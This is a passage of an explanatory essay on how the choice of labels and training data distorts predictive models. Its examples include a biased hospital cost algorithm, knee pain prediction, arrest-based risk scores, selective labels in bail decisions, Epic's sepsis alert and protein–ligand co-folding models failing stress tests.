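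Their experiments with labels come closer to showing that. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the cost model's top 3% and 26.7% of the conditions model's. The cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the conditions model's, the largest difference in performance between the models on any outcome. A developer who compared the models only on accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one, even though the patients in their top groups were quite different.

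Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the ones with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. Ignoring the scores and enrolling the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions overall would have made it 29.2%.

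The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from nearly 3.7 million patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients* reports that the manufacturer found 48,772 excess chronic conditions among Black patients. According to NIHCM, a health care research foundation, adding a prediction of chronic illnesses to the model reduced the bias by 84%.

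A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. A condition appears in the records only if someone diagnoses it. The Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients, so the true gap in illness may be larger than the measured one. Health systems also want to enroll the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. Changing the label from cost to illness does not test that assumption.

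### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

Obermeyer and his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan were also on a team that published work in 2021 using a different label for knee X-rays. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old research on white British patients. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, so many researchers had looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress. The team wanted to know whether the grades left out sources of pain inside the knee.

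The team trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported in that knee, because a model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would learn to miss whatever they missed. It used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients for training and development, and tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network also explained more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grades did.

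Even among patients of the same race, the network's predictions tracked pain better than the grades did. This is evidence against the worry that it had learned to recognize a patient's race from the X-ray and simply predicted more pain for Black patients. The racial mix of the training data also mattered. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

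The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, and the team couldn't tell which features of the image it used. If surgeons used the network's prediction of severity in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. But the study didn't test whether acting on the predictions would help patients, and nobody has followed such patients through surgery. Still, the X-rays contained information about pain that the standard label had left out. National Academies slides on the study suggest that others had not looked for it because every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays with the patient's own account of the pain are much harder to find.

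### Diagnoses that depend on seeing a doctor

A diagnosis looks like a much safer label than a bill. Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested this in a 2017 study, described in the blog post *On the Hazards of Proxies II*, with a model of stroke risk based on about 200,000 visits to a hospital's emergency department. The inputs were demographic data and each patient's diagnoses from the year before, and the label was a stroke diagnosis within a week of the visit. A hospital might use such a model to decide which patients to see first, since the early signs of a stroke can be subtle.

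The strongest predictors included earlier strokes and cardiovascular disease, as expected, but also accidental injury, colonoscopy and sinusitis. A few of these may have some real connection with stroke (patients sometimes stop taking blood thinners before a colonoscopy, for example), but a simpler explanation for the list as a whole is the way strokes are recorded. A stroke enters the records only if the patient notices symptoms, seeks care, has the right tests and receives the diagnosis. People who see a doctor about blocked sinuses or have a screening colonoscopy use medical care a lot, so doctors are more likely to find and record their strokes. The model had therefore learned to predict use of medical care as well as stroke.

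If a hospital used this model to set priorities, it would move frequent users of care up the queue and people who rarely see a doctor down it. Measures of accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the test data come from the same records. The problem was visible in the list of predictors, since a reader with medical knowledge could see that some of them made no sense as causes or signs of stroke. That check is easy, but it requires a list of predictors that a person can inspect, which a neural network that reads images or free text does not have.

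### Arrests and offending

American judges often use a risk score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score is meant to estimate whether the person will reoffend, but developers train it on later arrests or convictions, because nobody has a record of undetected offenses. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* cites research from Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study it cites used mobile phone movements to measure actual speeding, and found that neighborhoods with the same amount of speeding received different numbers of tickets.

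With a label like this, an extra input such as the defendant's neighborhood can make a model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting offenses. Suppose police make an arrest for one offense in five in a heavily policed neighborhood and one in ten elsewhere, and people in both places commit an average of 10 offenses a year. Two defendants, one from each place, were each arrested twice last year. The one from the heavily policed neighborhood probably committed about 10 offenses, and the other about 20. If each person's offending next year is halfway between last year's number and the average, the first will commit 10 offenses, leading to 2 arrests, and the second will commit 15, leading to 1.5.

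A model given each defendant's neighborhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first defendant, but a judge who reads its output as a risk of offending will wrongly conclude that the first defendant is riskier than the second. A model given only past arrests makes a smaller mistake by giving both the same score.

The paper turns this into a general rule. Leaving out an extra input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the extra input is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the extra input. The rule doesn't apply if neighborhoods have a strong enough effect on offending itself, or if the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise. With that kind of noise, more information helps as usual.

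Developers can measure how an input correlates with the label in their data, but they have to assume the direction of its correlation with the true outcome. The paper illustrates the effect of this assumption with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. The rearrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the offenses. Whether a model that used neighborhood as an input beat one that didn't depended on how strongly they assumed that neighborhoods affect offending.

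A developer can also keep the input and model how the label comes about. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) treat the true outcome as an unknown quantity and specify how it produces the recorded one. In a simulation of arrests, this predicted offending better than leaving out the neighborhood did. In a second example, they assumed that people without health insurance have worse symptoms by the time a doctor diagnoses their diabetes, and that nobody receives a false diagnosis. They took information about undiagnosed cases from public health research, since the diagnoses alone can't supply it. Without such information, a developer can still use the method to check how much the predictions change under different assumptions. If they change a lot, the label isn't good enough for the purpose.

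### What convenient labels have in their favor

Developers choose labels such as cost partly for practical reasons. Insurers already hold cost data on every member, in the same units and with few gaps, while health has no single precise measure. A common label also makes it possible to compare products. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including the one in the hospital study, it scored all of them on how well they predicted costs. The care program was also partly meant to save money, so cost predictions had some direct relevance.

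A large amount of slightly wrong data can also be more useful than a small amount of correct data. Suppose the true risk for a certain type of patient is 10%, but an easily collected stand-in label puts it at 8%. With enough records, a model trained on the stand-in will be off by 2 percentage points. That is more accurate than training on the correct label for only 100 such patients, where the typical chance error is 3 points, but less accurate than training on it for 10,000, where the error is 0.3 points. The comparison changes if the stand-in's error differs between groups, because the error then also affects how patients are ranked.

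Some labels that are closer to the goal are too hard to predict. Doctors would like twelve hours' warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but patients may show few signs that early. A model that predicts sepsis three or six hours ahead may be more useful because doctors can rely on it.

Even so, developers did not have to use total cost. The hospital study's labels for avoidable costs and chronic conditions came from existing claims and medical records. Avoidable costs were also closer to what care programs do, since research finds that these programs mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce overall costs. The knee researchers had a harder task because they depended on a publicly funded study in which thousands of patients reported their pain. Few developers could collect such a label on their own.

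### Causal conditions for an acceptable label

Guerdan and colleagues recommend starting with a diagram of how the label came to be recorded. It shows the model's inputs, the information available only to people, the decisions they make, the end goal and the label, with arrows showing which affect which. The diagram separates two questions that a test of accuracy combines: how the end goal produces the label and how well the inputs predict it. It also shows whether decisions can change the outcome, as treatment can, or whether the model estimates something already settled, such as whether a tumor is present. The method involves no calculation, and the diagram's quality depends on how well its author knows how the records were made.

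*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives more exact conditions for comparisons between groups. Some labels are effects of the true outcome, as a diagnosis is an effect of an illness. Such a label is acceptable if it doesn't depend on group among people with the same true outcome. Medical cost fails this test, at least if the number of chronic conditions is a fair measure of illness, because Black patients have lower medical costs than equally ill white patients. Other labels are causes of the true outcome, as high blood pressure is a cause of stroke. These are acceptable if the true outcome doesn't depend on group among people with the same value of the label.

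These conditions determine what a developer can learn from the proxy alone. Suppose two groups have the same score from a model, and the developer wants to know whether they also have the same average true outcome. If an acceptable label of the first kind differs between the groups, the true outcome must differ too. If the label doesn't differ, the true outcome still might, because a noisy label can hide the difference. For a label that causes the outcome, equal labels guarantee equal outcomes, but unequal labels aren't enough to show whether the outcomes differ.

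Ruling out the remaining possibilities takes a further assumption, which statisticians call faithfulness. Roughly, it means that real effects don't happen to cancel each other out in the data. Mhasawade and colleagues say they need a stronger version, but they leave stating it in full to future work. They also assume that the people in the data resemble those the model will be used on. The conditions themselves refer to an outcome that nobody has observed, so a developer has to argue for them from knowledge of the field or from a second, more trustworthy label.

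### Testing whether a model predicts something else

A model may also predict something its developers did not intend. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of a British welfare department that wanted to detect fraud but used a label that covered any inaccurate claim, including honest mistakes. She proposes a statistical test for this problem. The developer names one or more outcomes that are reasonable stand-ins for the goal, and one that the model should not predict, such as race, or anxiety when the goal is to detect depression. The model passes if it predicts every stand-in better than it predicts the unwanted outcome.

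The test recalibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, then compares their errors using a loss function, such as average squared error. Suppose that half of a college's students get good grades and half are women. A forecast of 50% for everyone has an average squared error of 0.25 on either outcome. If an admissions model's recalibrated scores have an error of 0.18 for good grades and 0.24 for gender, the scores carry much more information about grades. If both errors are 0.20, the scores predict gender as well as they predict grades, which is a reason to question what the model has learned. The test allows for chance because data sets are finite, and Coston designed it so that a model that predicts the unwanted outcome at least as well as the intended one will rarely pass.

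In her own admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, because the test may miss a real difference, but it is a reason to re-examine the label.

The test can be run without observing the true goal, but it requires yes-or-no outcomes, data on the unwanted outcome, and stand-ins that really are reasonable. The last requirement limits what a pass can show. If a developer accepted high cost as a stand-in for illness and tested the hospital's algorithm against race, the algorithm might well pass because it predicts cost better than race. It would still rank sick Black patients too low. For this reason, Coston recommends using the test alongside other validity checks.

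### How people choose when they can see the scores

Modern software can train a model on a new label within seconds and show how well the model predicts it. This should help developers consider more alternatives, but it may also push them toward whichever label is easiest to predict. Guo, Gotz and Wang tested this on 48 students who had some training in machine learning (*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, 2026). The students used survey data about college life during the COVID-19 pandemic to choose a label for whether a student's grades had suffered and, in a second task, whether a student's mental health had. They could use one of ten yes-or-no answers or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible labels.

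The tool came in four versions. One made no recommendations, and the other three ranked the possible labels by relevance to the goal, by how well a model predicted them, or by both. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of each label with a description of the goal. Each student used two versions, one for each task.

Students who had no recommendations, or only a ranking by the model's performance, chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant. Compared with a ranking by both performance and relevance, having no recommendations raised the model's performance on the chosen label by 0.84 standard deviations and lowered the label's relevance by 1.16. Without recommendations, students on average began with relevant labels and moved toward easier ones as they saw the model's results. They don't seem to have noticed, since students rated their final choices as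 "moderately relevant" whichever version they had used.

The researchers chose survey answers that would make relevance and performance conflict, so the experiment can't show how often developers face this choice. Professionals who know their field may also be less inclined than students to favor labels with higher performance scores. The performance measure may have strengthened the students' preference for those labels, because it was the share of true cases that the model found and didn't count false alarms. A broad label that applies to most students can do well on that measure even if the model has learned little. However, the result on relevance doesn't depend on the language model's scores, because Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the students' own judgments of which labels were closer to the goal.

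Showing a relevance score next to the performance score reduced the drift, and one would be easy to add to existing tools. But a score based on wording can only flag labels that sound wrong. It would not have flagged the stroke model's label, which was a diagnosis of stroke.

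## Outcomes recorded under past decisions

A label can be correct for every person in a dataset and still be the wrong thing to predict. Medical records show what happened to patients after a doctor chose their treatment, and a lender's records show what happened after someone approved the loan. The people who use a model often face the same decision again and want to know what would happen under each choice.

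### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to hospitalize and which to treat as outpatients. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, retells Brian Christian's account of the project. The label was whether a patient died, and nobody had reason to doubt the count of deaths. Caruana's neural network predicted them well. A second program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The team learned the likely reason from doctors, who often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The aggressive treatment there brought these patients' death rate below that of pneumonia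 patients in general.

Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care, 5% die with it, and 11% of other pneumonia patients die. If all the patients with asthma received intensive care, the records contain only the 5% and the 11%. A model that fits those records perfectly will rank patients with asthma as the safest. If a hospital then sends the patients ranked safest home, 150 of every 1,000 patients with asthma will die instead of 50.

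The model would look accurate if it were tested on more records. For patients with asthma, predicting a 5% risk of death gives an average squared error of 0.0475 on the recorded outcomes, while predicting 15%, the figure doctors need, gives 0.0575. A developer who compared these errors would choose the wrong prediction.

The recorded rate also depends on hospital policy, even when the disease is the same. If doctors sent a random 90% of patients with asthma to intensive care, the rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%. If they sent half, it would be 10%.

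Even the 15% may not be enough to decide who should get a bed, because a hospital wants to know how much a bed would help. If intensive care would lower other patients' risk from 11% to 9%, the benefit to them would be 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for patients with asthma. A patient who will die with or without intensive care has the highest risk but would not benefit from a bed.

### Target specification bias

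Tal calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. Designers use the recorded outcome as the label, but doctors want to know a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would happen to a patient under a decision that may differ from the actual one. In the pneumonia case, doctors wanted to know the risk of death if all patients received the same care. (Tal uses "target variable" for the outcome doctors want, not for the quantity the model learns to predict.)

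This problem differs from more familiar label errors, such as a clerk entering a positive test as negative or a test missing a disease. Better record-keeping and better tests reduce those errors, but they would not have helped here because the deaths were real and correctly recorded. Choosing a different label, as when a developer replaces medical cost with illness, would not have helped either, because death was already the right kind of outcome.

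In a summary of the paper, Tal adds that the bias tends to grow as the data improve. To see how, suppose in the invented example that 30% of the patients whose files mention asthma don't have it and received ordinary care. The death rate for "asthma" in the files is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 11% = 6.8%. Correcting the files lowers it to 5%, which is further from the 15% that the doctors need. Tal also points out that the bias affects both readable and unreadable models; the readable rule only made it easier to notice.

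A hospital that only wants to forecast next year's deaths under its present practice can judge a model by how well it fits the world as it is, which is all the model was trained to predict. That test isn't enough if the hospital uses the predictions to change its practice. Tal argues that even ideal labels are only stand-ins for what decision-makers want to know.

Tal suggests borrowing a practice from metrology, the science of measurement. Physicists define the second by the radiation of an undisturbed cesium atom, which no laboratory has. So they vary the density of the atoms in a clock, estimate what the frequency would be at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated error. Developers could likewise report a model's accuracy against the risk patients would face if they all received equal care, with an allowance for the uncertainty in that risk. This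 is much harder in a hospital, because nobody can vary patients' care as freely as physicists vary the density of atoms.

### Defendants whom nobody released

Every pneumonia patient has a recorded outcome, even if unusual care produced it. In other records, the decision determines whether there is an outcome at all. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released the defendant, and a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it made the loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that anyone who uses such records to evaluate a new system has data only from the system they hope to improve.

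The missing outcomes matter more because judges also use information that isn't in the file. In another invented example, 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 who have relatives in court, and 10% of them fail to return. The judge detains the other 40, of whom 40% would have failed to return. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this file, but the rate would be 22% if all 100 were released. The test data also lack outcomes for detained defendants, so they won't reveal the error. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) adds that loan applicants' choices can cause the same problem, since applicants probably also rely on private information when they accept or refuse a lender's terms.

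Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, got around part of this problem with a method called contraction, which uses the differences between lenient and strict decision-makers. It starts with the most lenient judge, whose cases have the fewest missing outcomes. The model ranks this judge's released defendants by risk, and the researchers remove the riskiest until the share released matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining defendants with the outcomes of those the stricter judge released. They never need a missing outcome, because they only remove people who were released.

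Suppose a lenient judge saw 1,000 defendants and released 900, of whom 180 failed to return to court. From those 900, the model picks the 200 it rates riskiest to detain, 90 of whom had failed to return. That leaves 700 released defendants and 90 failures. If a stricter judge with 1,000 similar defendants also released 700 but had 112 failures, the model's choices did better at the same release rate.

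*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also used differences in leniency to compare an algorithm with judges in bail cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) says the two papers show that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending, though it describes contraction as a heuristic.

The comparison assumes that the judges see similar defendants, which is plausible where courts assign cases almost at random. If the lenient judge mostly handles minor offenses, the model's results will look better partly because its caseload was easier. The comparison also assumes that judges affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people. A strict judge who also orders closer supervision for released defendants would break this assumption. The method can test only policies at least as strict as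 the most lenient judge's, because nobody knows what the 100 defendants that judge detained would have done. The example therefore tests the model's detentions added to the judge's own.

Some kinds of defendants may never go free under any judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for missing data fail here, because they require every case to have a reasonable chance of getting a label. It proposes using the experts' agreement instead, and recording a bad outcome when they consistently reject a case. This works if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a mistaken belief, the model will learn the mistake too.

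### What observation leaves open

More records of the same kind can't settle what a decision does, as an example with two variables shows. Suppose a hospital log records whether a pump has stopped and whether an alarm is sounding. In 10% of the entries both are true, and in the other 90% neither is. The log fits perfectly with two explanations, that a stopped pump sets off the alarm or that something else sets off the alarm, which then shuts down the pump.

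Now a nurse sets off the alarm at random moments by pressing its test button. If the alarm controls the pump, the pump will stop every time. If the pump controls the alarm, the pump will run as before and be stopped at only 10% of those moments. A few presses would therefore help distinguish the two explanations in a way that a million more log entries would not.

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that this example is typical. The hierarchy, which comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts questions into three levels: which things occur together, what would happen if somebody acted, and what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently. According to the theorem, for almost every possible causal system, complete answers at one level leave some questions at the next level open. Another system could match the first on everything an observer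 might record and still respond differently to some action. Answering such questions takes an experiment or an assumption about what causes what, and for the pump a wiring diagram would be enough.

Most of what Tal calls counterfactual belongs to the second level. Doctors want the average risk for a type of patient under a given treatment, and an experiment can measure that. Whether a particular patient who died would have lived is a third-level question, and even a perfect trial may not answer it. If half the patients given a drug die, and half of those not given it also die, the drug may do nothing, or it may save some patients and kill as many others.

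### A sepsis alert and the doctors' own suspicions

Past decisions can be recorded in a model's inputs as well as its labels. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

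Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which evaluations published in 2026 still treat as the latest. The company counted 731 hospitals using it by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

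They used a standard research definition of sepsis, which has two parts. The first is a suspected infection, meaning a doctor ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first of them within a set period around that order. The second is a rise of at least two points in a score for organ failure around the same time. A computer can apply this definition to every patient's records. But if no doctor suspected an infection, there will be no cultures or antibiotics, and the patient will count as not having had sepsis.

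A model can also appear to detect a condition before doctors do when it is actually reacting to their decisions. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics, the model's score jumps at 3 p.m. because of the order, and the patient meets the full definition of sepsis at 6 p.m. An evaluation that counts back from 6 p.m. will credit the model with three hours' warning. This was a concern with Epic's first version, which used antibiotics as an input. Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined how sepsis models performed before treatment began, and Wong and colleagues cite them to explain why it matters when doctors themselves recognize sepsis.

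For their own check, Wong and colleagues ignored every prediction made after a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The second version lost little of its ability to rank patients:

| Health system | AUROC before full definition met | AUROC before doctors' first order | Median warning before full definition met | Median warning before doctors' first order |
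|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the definition, but its performance fell below moderate in the stricter test. So most of the second version's success does not depend on doctors having placed these orders, though at the Oregon hospital the stricter test cut the median warning time by two thirds. The second version still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis by this definition.

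The stricter test still misses cases that doctors never treated. It also leaves out patients who met the definition within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts were also live during the study, so when a doctor responded to one by ordering a culture and antibiotics, that response helped make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old one.

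### Estimating what nobody recorded

The most reliable way to learn a decision's effects is to make it at random in some cases. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for the chance to enroll in public health insurance. Winners and losers were alike on average, so researchers could attribute later differences in health to the offer of insurance.

A lender can do something similar by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, although some of them won't repay. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* studies how to weigh the cost of getting such labels against their later benefit. In the simplest case, which ignores all differences between applicants, the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as labels accumulate, so the lender should be most generous at the start, when it knows least. A hospital can't do this for asthma, because it would have to withhold intensive care from patients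 who need it.

Developers who can't randomize may try to estimate the missing outcomes from existing records. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) developed a method for doing this when the label is also inaccurate. They point out that the decision can change how inaccurate the label is. They reanalyzed data on the care management program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, using high cost as the label for high medical need. Among patients without high need, 37% of those outside the program had high costs, compared with 64% of those in it. Among patients with high need, 39% of those outside the program did not have high costs, compared with 13% of those in it. These differences would make sense if closer supervision raises costs.

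The method trains a separate model for each decision. The model for outcomes without the program uses only patients who were not enrolled, and gives extra weight to those who resemble enrolled patients, so that the weighted group looks like the whole population. The method also corrects for label error, with separate error rates for each decision. This is in effect the same correction for missed and false cases as in the example of the two groups. If the records of patients outside the program include 60% of the true cases and wrongly mark 10% of healthy people as cases, a recorded risk of 25% means a true risk of 30%.

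Guerdan and colleagues first tried the method on 60,000 artificial examples for which they knew the outcomes under both decisions. A model trained directly on the true outcomes was right about 77% of the time. Their method reached 73% to 75% with the true error rates and 65% to 69% with estimated ones. A model that accounted for neither label errors nor the effect of the decision reached 47% to 56%. Training on error-free labels without accounting for the effect of the decision gave only about 61%, and more data of the same kind did not improve the result.

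The method depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records. The label's error rates must be the same for all patients who have the same true outcome and received the same decision. Guerdan and colleagues admit that this assumption is unreasonable in some settings, including the care program. The file must also contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. In the bail example, the file left out the relatives, whom the judge could see in court.

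Every type of patient must also have had some chance of receiving each decision. Guerdan and colleagues think this is often a reasonable assumption, because people use predictive models for uncertain cases and deal with the obvious ones separately. The paper on expert consistency is less optimistic, and the pneumonia example supports its view. If doctors sent every patient with asthma to intensive care, no one could estimate the 15% from the records. If they made a few exceptions, those patients were probably the mildest cases.

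Estimating the error rates also requires outside knowledge. A developer might know the true share of people with the condition, or know that some patients are certain to have it and others certain not to. Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on data from the Oregon lottery and a job training experiment, adding label errors themselves. The method did well with the true error rates but poorly when it assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome. In the Oregon data, no one's risk was higher than about 85%. The researchers could check this only because they had the true outcomes, which a developer who needs the method doesn't have.

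When these assumptions are hard to defend, a developer can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much the answer depends on them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives ranges instead of single values for cases where the decision-maker may know more than the file contains. Of the 100 defendants with identical files, the judge released 60, and 6 of those failed to return. From the records alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 40 detained defendants would have failed to return, to 46%, if all of them would have.

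Suppose the developer assumes that the detained defendants were at least as risky as the released ones, but no more than four times as risky. The range then shrinks to 10–22%. A court that releases anyone with a risk below 30% could act on that without knowing the exact figure. The result still depends on the limit of four, but people who know the court can now argue about whether four is too low.

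## Conditions the data never sampled

A detained defendant still appears in the court's files, with only the outcome missing, but many datasets lack whole kinds of cases. For example, nobody may have switched off a particular gene, or nobody may be able to grow a particular type of cell in a laboratory. Coverage is the range of inputs and conditions in the training data. A developer can check a model within that range against records held back from training. The model still produces answers outside that range, but the data don't determine what those answers should be.

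### Models that agree on every record

Suppose a laboratory treats cell cultures with a drug and records the percentage of cells that die. The technicians always raise the dose and the exposure time together, from 1 milligram for 1 hour to 5 milligrams for 5 hours in steps of 1, and the percentage rises from 10% to 50% in steps of 10 points. If d is the dose in milligrams and t is the time in hours, the formulas 10d, 10t and 5d + 5t all fit these records exactly. But for 4 milligrams over 1 hour, they give 40%, 10% and 25% respectively.

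Another thousand records of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between the formulas, and neither would a test on held-back records, because d equals t in all of them. A single culture treated with 4 milligrams for 1 hour would rule out at least two of the three.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which a model needs a bad rule to get the best score. For example, one program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In an underspecified process, a model with a sound rule would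 score just as well as one with a bad rule, and chance determines which one the developer gets.

To detect the problem, the researchers retrained models while changing only arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts from. The models scored about the same on held-back data but differed in stress tests, which check how a model behaves on specially designed inputs. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. One kind of stress test alters a single input in a way that should have a known effect and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

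### Binding sites that no longer bind

A group at the University of Basel applied a test of this kind to programs that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. On one standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a meter) of its measured position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier program. According to the university's press article, *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025), this success puzzled the group's leader, Markus Lill, because only about 100,000 structures of proteins with bound small molecules were available for training. His group wanted to know whether the programs had learned why molecules bind.

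Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in CDK2 hold ATP's negatively charged end. The team designed three versions of the protein, each changing all eleven amino acids that touch ATP. The first replaced them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. The second replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket where ATP binds. The third replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity. The team then ran AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on the altered proteins.

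With glycine, all four programs left ATP in roughly its original position. With phenylalanine, two of them kept it entirely inside the blocked pocket and the other two still placed it close by. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. To check what should have happened, the team simulated the forces between the atoms and found that ATP was bound 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% of the time in the glycine version and never in the other two versions. The glycine result is therefore weak evidence against the programs, since ATP might still bind there, but the programs clearly failed on the other two versions.

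The team repeated the changes on 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. Among high-confidence predictions, 78% were close to the measured position when the protein was intact, and 42% to 52% were still close after the protein was changed, depending on the version of the change. The confidence scores were little help in detecting these cases, because the share of unchanged positions was about the same at high and low confidence.

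Masters and colleagues think the programs' inputs explain much of this. Most of these programs search databases for related proteins and use what they find as input. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects the search results, so the program receives almost the same information. The training data may contribute too. A structure of a protein with its ligand can enter an archive only if the two bound, so the programs were trained on very few examples of molecules that don't bind.

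Thin coverage can't be the whole explanation. The team found no relation between the number of training examples for a protein and how the predictions responded to the changes. The programs also responded to some alterations. When the team added methyl groups to a sugar, which weakens its binding, one program moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first addition and two others moved it gradually. Jacobs's claim that altered ligands made no difference to the programs is therefore too strong.

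Chemists mostly work with real proteins, so they need to know how well the programs do on proteins unlike those in the archive. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that accuracy depends strongly on similarity to the training data, which are unevenly spread across protein families. In *Black-box data*, Naef and Bronstein (2026) cite a count of 11,016 high-quality structures of proteins with ligands. These came from more than 500 protein families, but ten families supplied over 45% of them.

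A program with these limits can still help with part of the job. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes searches for new ligands that started from either AlphaFold 2's predicted protein shapes or experimental ones, and the two did about equally well. In such searches, the prediction supplies only the protein's shape, and separate physics-based software scores how well each molecule fits.

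### Genes that nobody had switched off

Biologists can switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't afford to do this for every gene in every kind of cell, so developers have built models to predict the results. Some are foundation models, which developers train on general data, here the gene activity of millions of cells, and then adapt to a particular task.

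Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with very simple rules. Their first test used a cancer cell line in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. One simple rule assumed that the two effects add up:

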